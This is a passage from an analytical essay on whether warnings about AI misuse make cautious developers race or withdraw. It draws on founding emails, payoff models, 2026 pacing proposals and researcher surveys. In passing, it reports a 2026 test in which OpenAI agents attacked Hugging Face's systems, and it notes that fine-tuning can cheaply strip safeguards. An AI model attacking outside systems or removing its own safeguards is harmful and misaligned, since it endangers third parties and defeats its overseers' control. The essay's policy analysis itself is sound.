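How a developer responds to a misuse warning also depends on how hard it thinks alignment is. Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes that people who expect alignment to be easy are often more interested in competition, because they assume that whoever builds advanced AI will be able to use it. Those who expect it to be very hard favour caution. He cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 percent, and others above 95 percent. The same warning could therefore lead one well-informed developer to speed up and another to slow down.

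Progress on alignment may strengthen the motive to race. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a dictator needs an AGI that follows orders. If they are right, then as alignment improves, the outcome depends more on who owns the AGI.

In their view, much also depends on whose goals the AGI serves. If it served everyone whose interests count morally, there would be no one outside that group for it to harm. They also distinguish an AGI that shares its owners' goals at one moment from one that keeps following those goals as they change. The second kind is far more useful for a long plan to seize power. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a partly aligned AGI might be obedient enough for one catastrophic misuse but not enough to rule out a takeover by the AGI itself. Racing seems likely to make dangerous combinations of these traits more common, because it leaves little time to work out whose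 goals an AGI should serve or to test how reliably it serves them.

People who hold this view think some current techniques make misuse easier, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Companies use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it can also train a model to serve almost anyone's wishes. In a related method, constitutional AI, a model supplies the feedback. The researchers who developed it acknowledged that it makes training "pernicious systems" easier. A small amount of further training can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

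Anyone who can use a model can try to jailbreak it, but retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal workings usually requires the weights. A developer that races to build AGI in private would therefore leave its own staff able to do all three. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with an aligned AGI's power. If they are right, the developer's belief that it is more ethical than its rivals isn't much comfort, since even the most ethical of several untrustworthy developers could do terrible things.

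### Did this fear create OpenAI?

OpenAI's founding is probably the best available test of the view, because a lawsuit later made public the private emails in which its founders discussed their motives. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that some physicists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. A month later, he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, because spreading the power widely seemed safest to him.

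The fear of DeepMind soon affected spending. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, asked Musk how much OpenAI should pay recruits. Musk told him to offer more, and wrote in the same message that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). In another email that month, he asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months (OpenAI, 2024).

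The founders later came to fear the same thing of one another. In 2017 they agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and according to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, objected in an email that September. They wrote, in the text reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded Musk that he was afraid Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, might create such a dictatorship, and said they were too. They therefore called it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose, in a passage quoted by Futurism. Musk left in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023.

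OpenAI's founders said they feared misuse by whoever controlled AGI, and they responded by starting a new developer, as the view predicts. This counts against the claim that such fears drive people away from AGI development. The emails are better evidence of motive than a company's public statements, but the founders had good reason to describe their ambitions to each other in flattering terms, and OpenAI published its selection of emails to win an argument with Musk.

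The case also fits the view imperfectly in other ways. The emails show a fear of one particular company, but they don't show that a public warning caused it. Altman also believed that nobody could stop AI, and without that belief the same fear might have led him to campaign against AGI. The founders at first promised to share their work rather than release little, because they thought many equally capable AIs could keep one bad actor in check. In January 2016, after Musk forwarded a critic's warning that openness could increase the danger, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. The warning concerned both misuse and accidents, and Sutskever said nothing about slowing down.

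Whether the new company made AGI more dangerous is a separate question. In the invented example, adding a fifth developer as careful as the cautious pair would reduce the risk from 25 to 22 percent and shorten the expected wait from 30 months to 24. This assumes nobody else reacts, but on the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to all of OpenAI's staff, and he wanted to raise everyone's pay. According to Windows Central, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo sees a greater harm. He thinks OpenAI's founding wrecked an earlier plan to use Google's lead to work on safety. His argument assumes Google would have used its lead that way, which nobody can now test.

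A developer that races because it fears a rival may find another to fear once it has overtaken the first. OpenAI might have eased off after overtaking Google if fear of Google had been its only reason for urgency. In December 2024 it called itself the leading AI research lab, and in the same post said it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader. Musk had already raised concerns about China in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about its AI plans to his co-founders. He warned that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and suggested this was another reason to change course. A developer may also have commercial reasons to keep racing, and outsiders can't easily distinguish these from fear.

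### Anthropic began with a different fear

Anthropic's founding supports the view less directly. In Scott Alexander's account, concern about safety again led people to start another AI company, which counts against the idea that worried people leave the field. But he was describing worry about how to build AI safely, so the case doesn't show that fear of terrorists or dictators makes anyone speed up.

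That fear is easier to find in what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later. *Against racing to AGI* cites both him and Altman for the claim that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. This makes misuse a reason to stay ahead, but Amodei wrote it when Anthropic was already several years old, so it can't explain why the company was founded.

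Karnofsky's own career is a small piece of evidence of the same kind. He had argued that people overrate competition, then went to work for Anthropic, one of the leading competitors. The 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* covers his work there and the case for working there, among other topics. His move fits the idea that worried people join the developer they trust most, but his worry was chiefly about accidents and reckless races rather than misuse.

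### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* mainly about countries, and they argue from each country's own interests. They start by granting the racer a good deal. AGI may come soon, it may give its owner enough power to dominate everyone else, and it may matter a great deal who that owner is. They then change the payoffs one step at a time. These are the payoffs to one of two rivals:

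| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to race or to hold back. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

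The conclusion depends mostly on the last step. In the third row, a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. So on these numbers, the dangers of a race and doubts about the prize aren't enough to make either country stop. The conclusion holds only if cooperating is worth more to a country than racing while its rival holds back.

The bottom row also helps to explain why misuse warnings might have the effect that Karnofsky fears. The payoffs are meant only to show an order of preference, but taken literally they make holding back worthwhile if the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back too. Now suppose a warning convinces a country that the rival would use AGI to enslave it, so that the payoff for letting the rival race alone falls from 0 to −3. The country should then hold back only if the rival is more than two-thirds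 likely to do the same. A warning about accidents changes a different number. If it lowers the payoff when both race from 1 to −1, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. (This extension is not in the paper.)

The rival's choice isn't fixed either. If one side races, the other may decide that it must race too, or that mutual restraint is hopeless. A country that races because it thinks a race is inevitable can therefore cause one. The paper noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between companies and countries, and that many leading models had public weights, which did not look like an all-out race between states. *Superintelligence and the triple risk of an AI race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,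 while Donald Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Two of its three authors also wrote the earlier paper, so it is not an independent check. The evidence is also about governments, and companies can race each other for money even if governments don't.

Racing may not keep AGI away from the people the racer fears. *Against racing to AGI* uses a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects against the most capable state attackers, and it puts AI companies at around level two or three. A state that can steal a model's weights benefits from its rival's speed. Musk's worry about China was an argument for keeping AGI from a feared rival, and it supports better security at least as well as more speed.

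The alternatives are deterrence and cooperation. Under deterrence, states would threaten to sabotage or attack any project that came close to a decisive advantage. The authors are unsure whether this is wise, because threats against data centres could lead to nuclear war and wouldn't stop improvements in chips and algorithms, which would eventually let developers do without huge data centres. They are more confident about cooperation, such as agreements to test for safety or not to build AGI yet, with compliance checks and penalties large enough to make cheating a losing strategy. Under such rules, a careful developer would have the advantage over a careless one. The authors don't estimate how likely countries are to agree, but note that Cold War rivals did cooperate.

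A developer that races only because it fears misuse ought to welcome a rule that binds all developers, because the rule would restrain the rivals it fears. If the developer keeps racing when an enforceable rule is available, fear of misuse was probably not its main reason.

### Telling racing apart from withdrawal

Public releases are a poor test of whether a misuse warning makes cautious developers speed up or drives them out, because a company that withdraws and one that races in secret will both release less. Internal figures are more revealing. If a credible warning made careful developers speed up, those most worried about misuse would afterwards spend more on computing power, hire faster and shorten their accident testing, compared with equally careful developers that worried less. If it drove them out, they would cut their spending and start fewer large training runs, relative to that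 same group. For individuals, the evidence is whether worried researchers who resign join a new AI company or leave AGI development altogether.

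## The views that warnings make development safer or change little

People who think warnings make development safer expect staff, customers, legislators and careless rivals to respond in ways that outweigh the harm from a few careful developers leaving.

Katja Grace argued much of this case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which AI Impacts published in December 2022. She wrote about extinction and several ways to slow AI down, including spreading alarm. She expected that if the public broadly condemned AI progress, this would affect people's choice of jobs, AI companies' policies and national laws.

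### Restraint without a treaty

Grace was partly answering Scott Alexander's fear that careful companies would slow down while reckless ones carried on. She thinks people with this worry imagine only one kind of coordination, a worldwide agreement that everyone has a reason to break. But people often all avoid doing something without having agreed to. Almost nobody eats sand, because nobody gains by it. Plenty of people admire Victorian clothes, but almost nobody wears them in the street because it would look strange. If AGI would probably kill whoever built it, accurate information might be enough to deter most people from building it. If the danger is less clear-cut, stigma could still help deter them, and so could local laws that governments pass separately for similar reasons.

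She also doubts that AI development is an arms race in the strict sense, and explains why with a simple game whose payoffs she says she made up. Two players each have ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, and works out the case where that chance is 50 percent. Her payoffs imply that building is always the better choice if the chance is below 45 percent, and never if it is above 90 percent. In between, each player does best by copying the other. A warning that raises a developer's estimate from 30 to 60 percent could therefore persuade it to hold back, provided its rival does too.

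Even a developer whose rival refuses to stop may do better to slow down. In a more detailed example from AI Impacts, the rival puts all its effort into speed. A developer that puts everything into safety gives up any chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. In Grace's model this is the better choice, even though she assumes the rival would handle victory somewhat worse, because the rival winning with half the possible safety work is better than the developer winning with none. This depends on the rival using the research, which an incautious developer may not do.

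*Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argued that one side can win a conventional arms race, whereas the winner of an AI arms race may be the AI itself. This reasoning is stronger for accidents than for misuse, because a dictator with an obedient AGI would win in the ordinary sense. A warning about misuse therefore has to work through stigma and law, since it doesn't make AGI look like something no sensible person would want.

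### Warnings from inside the companies

Grace guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Events in 2026 partly tested this guess, because several of those leaders began issuing warnings themselves.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of the most advanced AI work, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

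More than 1,200 people signed the request, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories didn't agree on much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

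The signatories don't dispute that a company that slowed down alone would lose its place. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down, which is why they want tools that work on everyone. Signing didn't slow any company down, so the letter couldn't have put careful developers behind. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that warnings make development safer. The letter is also mainly a warning about loss of control. Misuse comes up in the signatories' personal comments, such as one by Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who worries that new models raise the stakes of both misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks.

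In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers of AI, but they aren't what changed his mind. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

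His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to accept evaluators whatever its rivals did. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls this promise credible because keeping it means spending money and giving up confidentiality. Keeping it may not slow Anthropic down much, though, so the promise is weak evidence about whether a careful company can slow down alone and stay competitive.

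Amodei's proposed slowdown relies on rules that bind his rivals. He calls regulation the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). Since laws take time, he also wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law so that rival companies could discuss joint limits on their pace.

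Such an exemption wouldn't restrain China. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives another reason to think the lead could survive: Chinese developers would have less American work to copy. They are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work, for example by training on the answers of American models.

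That would weaken the selection effect. Suppose that half of the incautious pair's speed in the earlier invented example comes from copying the cautious pair. If the cautious pair halved their speed, the incautious pair would slow by a quarter. The accident risk would rise from 25 percent to 28 percent instead of 30, and the expected wait for AGI would grow to four years instead of 3.3.

### What the warnings have changed so far

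Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the full plan. At the end of September, the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to regulate themselves.

By 30 November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. That day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law with independent audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He suggested, for example, that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman responded the same day by proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human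 intelligence.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next large model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continued. Evaluators had started work inside the company. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

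Companies that coordinate a slowdown without a law behind it risk being sued under competition law. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption from competition law. If their argument succeeds, companies that are afraid to slow down alone may break the law by agreeing to do it together.

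Amodei also describes a way for caution to spread without law or agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This partly answers Ben R.'s worry about the loss of thoughtful staff. If Amodei is right, careful recruits can influence a careless company even when they turn it down for a competitor it wants to match.

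Amodei has an interest in people believing this story, and he gives no examples of companies that changed. thezvi suspects that some applicants exaggerate how much a practice matters to them because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic's speed pushes its rivals to go faster. A practice that spreads through hiring could still do more good than harm, but only if it reduces the danger by more than the extra speed increases it.

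It is also hard to say how much of this change came from warnings. Axios points out that people had warned about AI for a decade. Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", so an accident seems to have affected him more than years of argument. The earlier warnings may have helped people see the accident as a sign of something worse, but nobody can tell how people would have reacted without those warnings.

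A better example for misuse came in April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this news pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. But Anthropic had a working model as evidence, unlike most people who warn about misuse.

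### Why the race might continue anyway

Alternatively, warnings may keep people informed while money, rivalry between states and the rewards of building AGI first continue to determine how fast it is developed. Nobody seems to have set this view out in full for misuse warnings, but several people have argued parts of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He reasons that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects five other developers to be able to build a dangerous AGI two years after the leading developer can. In his view, a warning can fully persuade the leaders and still not change the outcome. This supports premise 4 of the selection argument, that others fill the gap, but undermines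 premise 5, that it matters who they are, because he expects a disaster whoever builds AGI.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks attempts to slow AGI research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like new technology for creating jobs and curing diseases. He also expects such attempts to do harm by turning AI researchers against the people who work on safety.

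Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter post about Amodei's September essay, that the main obstacle to a slowdown is that governments want to win. He takes Amodei's worries seriously and grants that other AI leaders do too. But he doesn't expect a slowdown, because it would need the support of both Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who he says rejected the idea. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

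The financial pressure is also large. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to UA.News. It is reasonable to infer that investors with so much at stake will resist a long slowdown, but neither outlet claims that this pressure makes warnings useless.

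Grace thinks people exaggerate such pressures. In her AI Impacts essay, she describes a habit of treating any nonzero force as overwhelming and any temporary delay as no delay. Even an enormous economic or medical benefit doesn't guarantee that anybody will pursue it quickly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing huge numbers of people. Grace also thinks that even a year's delay could be valuable, because public opinion and relations between countries can change in that time.

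The view that warnings change little fits what governments have done about the speed of AI development since September 2026 better than it fits what companies have done. It doesn't fit governments perfectly, since the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If the view is right, it removes most of the reason to keep quiet, because warnings that hardly affect what developers do can't drive many careful ones out of the race.

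### Rules that leave AI in fewer hands

Public alarm about misuse may lead to rules that make another kind of misuse easier. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, worries about this on his blog, Windows on Theory. He describes a future in which job losses have already turned people against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public. AI companies continue to use the best ones for their own research, and the government uses them for national security. Rumours spread about what these models can do, China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side attacks while it has a temporary advantage.

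Barak has doubts about a pause too. It might protect the companies already in front, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested weapons. If companies had to stop training new models but could still sell existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers during the pause. Inspectors with enough access to enforce a pause could also become too powerful.

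Critics of Amodei's plan make a commercial version of this objection. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a burden Anthropic accepted voluntarily becomes an advantage once the government imposes it on competitors that hadn't accepted it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't.

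These objections apply more to badly designed rules than to warnings. Barak's own essay is a long warning, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks, and he wants the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government to have strong AI models. He also remains open to a pause, if others can verify it. He was pleasantly surprised that a detailed plan from the AI Futures Project would make all AI research transparent and spread the technology widely.

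Reducing the number of AI developers could also reverse the selection effect. In the invented example, if compliance costs drove out one of the two incautious developers, the accident risk would fall from 25 to 20 percent. If they drove out one of the two cautious developers instead, it would rise to 30 percent. The result depends on whether the small companies that can't afford to comply are also the incautious ones, which Sacks's complaint about cost doesn't establish. In either case, the remaining developers would have fewer rivals to stop them from misusing an AGI.

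### Warning only the developers

Some people want AI developers to be frightened but the public and regulators to stay calm. They argue that frightened researchers take more care, and that well-informed sceptics can watch for dangerous work and criticise it. Frightened regulators might impose crude limits or demand proof that AI is completely safe, which is probably impossible to provide. Researchers would then become more secretive, and the sceptics could no longer see what the careless ones were doing.

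Grace replies to part of this in her AI Impacts essay. She points out that ignorant rules often slow things down, usually by accident, because obstructing a field takes much less understanding than running it well. If regulators only want to slow AI down, they don't need to know much about it. But the selection argument is about who slows down, and a crude rule might burden careful developers more than careless ones. Her reply also doesn't address secrecy. Amodei's evaluators might help with that, since they would see work that outside critics can't, but only if companies gave them enough access.

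Warning only developers also makes a selection effect more likely, because those who ignore the warning would face neither public stigma nor new laws.

Companies with thousands of employees can't easily keep safety worries to themselves in any case. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Some wanted to stop training new ones, as Ya Libnan recounts. Amodei then publicly confirmed part of the report. Companies that want a common rule also have to explain to legislators why it is needed.

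Technical details are easier to contain. Someone who finds a way to make a model help with a weapon can tell its developer privately, and the developer can fix the problem before would-be abusers learn how it works. The public can still know that such problems exist. If developers hid even that and were found out, people would have good reason to trust them less the next time they said a model was safe.

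## Who responds to warnings, and how

The argument that warnings drive out cautious developers assumes that misuse warnings deter some developers from building AGI (premise 2) and that those developers are more careful about accidents than the ones who stay (premise 3). Surveys can show what AI researchers worry about and what work they would rather avoid, but resignations, refused contracts and halted training runs are better evidence of what they and their employers will give up.

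### What AI researchers worry about

AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the results of the fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and removing people invited by mistake left 1,580.

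Respondents to the survey rated how much concern various possibilities deserved over the next thirty years. About 70 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and a similar share did for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The figure was 83 percent for AI making false information easier to spread, but only 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

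Most of these researchers already accept the warning about misuse, but they disagree about whether AI should slow down. When asked what worldwide pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. If 70 percent worry about dangerous groups and 34 percent want a slower pace, at least half of the worried researchers don't want a slowdown (assuming the same mix of people answered both questions). Wanting the whole world to slow down is also a much weaker commitment than slowing your own work.

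The sample has a serious gap for testing premise 2. According to the survey paper, it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. These researchers are the people most likely to build AGI. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object that earlier rounds of the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as forecasters and asked them to put a probability on human extinction. Their own survey ran in June and July 2024 and drew 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had recently published AI papers. The team read the 3,718 answers to one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted them into categories by hand.

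Malicious use came first, at 10.6 percent. Another 9.9 percent fell under "misuse", which in this survey means incorrect or inappropriate use, including by people who mean no harm. Alignment and control came to 4.0 percent, and existential risk to 3 percent. According to Karanam, a co-author of the survey, the existential risk figure was the same in universities and in industry, which suggests that a sample with more company researchers would look similar. But "industry" covers far more than the few companies trying to build AGI.

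In the London survey, 87 percent of these researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. A scientist with that view can fully agree with a warning about terrorists and still keep working on AI.

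Two smaller surveys asked about top concerns in other ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts pick three worries for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. In October 2026, the technology site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about the main danger of the next ten years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports the results, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that the participants had all written or contributed to papers on AI.

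| Survey | People answering | Worry about misuse | Worry about the AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | About 70% very concerned about dangerous groups | 46% very concerned about an AI with the wrong goals |
| University College London, mid-2024 | 3,718 | 10.6% named malicious use as their one worry | 4.0% named alignment and control |
| Expert study, published 2026 | 272 | 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three | 21.6% put dangerous capabilities in their top three |
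| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger | Fewer than 28.2% named alignment |

Misuse comes out ahead in every row, even in two surveys whose designers disagree about how to study the subject. The percentages aren't comparable between rows because the questions differ so much, and "dangerous capabilities" in the third row isn't only about accidents, since a terrorist could use them too.

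The Cybernews poll is the only one from after the summer of 2026, when AI agents at leading companies attacked outside systems. According to Alliancy, nearly 40 percent of its respondents wanted the most powerful models to develop more slowly, and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt. That is well above the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in 2024. But the poll had only 103 respondents and its question was worded differently, so it is weak evidence of a trend. It also doesn't show whether respondents were motivated by fear of misuse or of accidents.

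### Do the same people worry about both?

Premise 3 depends on whether people who fear misuse take more care against accidents. None of these surveys measured that, and no other study appears to have either.

The published totals don't show how far worry about misuse overlaps with worry about misaligned AI. Among 100 researchers who match the AI Impacts figures, 70 worry about dangerous groups using AI and 46 worry about an AI with the wrong goals. If all 46 are among the 70, about two thirds of the people who fear misuse also fear misaligned AI, and nobody else does. But the totals fit equally well if only 16 people have both worries. Then fewer than a quarter of the people who fear misuse also fear misaligned AI, while all 30 of those who aren't much worried about misuse do. If a warning drove away the people who fear misuse, the researchers who remained would be less worried about misaligned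 AI in the first case and more worried in the second.

Some overlap seems likely, since people who tick "extreme concern" for one item on a list tend to tick it for others. The London survey can't show overlap because it asked for a single worry. Choosing three from a list of 24 has a milder version of the same problem, because picking one danger leaves less room for another. O'Donovan and colleagues checked whether worries went with other traits, including gender, place of work and belief that AGI is inevitable, but they didn't check care in building AI.

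One respondent had no fear of a superintelligent AI going rogue, but worried about what armies, criminals and profit-hungry companies would do with much less intelligent systems. If this researcher ran an AI company, a misuse warning might well persuade them to close it, but the field would lose somebody with no evident interest in preventing loss of control.

Even a strong overlap between the worries would support only half of premise 3. Caution means giving up speed or profit, but people can report concern in a survey without giving up anything. Plenty of people who are extremely concerned about the climate still fly, for example.

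*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. This fits the explanation drawn from Scott Alexander's essay, that careful companies heed safety arguments because their staff mix with the people who make those arguments. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety, in which case more warnings wouldn't change many minds. The finding concerns catastrophic risk in general rather than misuse.

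### Which work they would refuse

Military work is a more concrete test. Not everyone considers it misuse, but people who object to it usually fear what the customer will do with a system that works as intended.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, asked about this after Google employees protested against a Pentagon project in 2018. For its survey, published as *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), CSET emailed roughly 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses (4 percent).

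Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, 38 percent were positive and nearly 40 percent neutral. Less than a quarter were negative, and CSET puts the share who felt extremely negative at only 7 percent, or about ten people. The most common reasons for refusing were discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology and concern about causing harm. These are the worries about misuse that matter for this argument, but few respondents objected.

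People's willingness also depended on what the project was for. Aiken and colleagues described a hypothetical project and varied its purpose between humanitarian relief, office work and the battlefield. Respondents were most willing to do the humanitarian work. The battlefield version involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, a milder use than a weapon that picks its own targets, so the survey probably understates how many people would object to the uses they find worst.

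According to Executive Gov (2022), RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021 and found that at least 33 percent of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Engineers can be uncomfortable with such uses without refusing military work, though. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares two surveys and concludes that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects.

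If a few percent of a company's staff would refuse to work on a military contract, the company can usually assign other employees to it. Those who refuse don't have to leave AI. Someone who objects to a targeting system can ask for a transfer and spend the next year making the company's main model more capable.

One result in the CSET survey fits the rival view that fear of misuse makes developers hurry. Respondents said they most trusted universities and their own employers to develop AI in the public interest, while a minority trusted the government and the military. A developer that fears misuse has a reason to race only if it thinks itself more ethical than its rivals, and these respondents were at least inclined to think well of their employers. But the survey is six years old and predates the companies' open pursuit of AGI at today's scale, so it doesn't show what the staff of OpenAI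 or Anthropic would do now.

### People who left

Several prominent staff left OpenAI in 2024, and many observers took this as evidence that the company had lost its cautious people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Leike resigned in May and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week but made no such complaint, and said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI.

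Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy, resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. John Schulman, a co-founder who helped create ChatGPT, left in August to concentrate on alignment and said OpenAI had supported that work. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, left in October to speak and publish more freely.

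The reasons the five gave for leaving were mostly about accidents or independence, and none gave fear of criminals or dictators as his main reason. Most had been working on safeguards or policy. Schulman and Sutskever were the clearest exceptions, since both had done a great deal to make OpenAI's models more capable.

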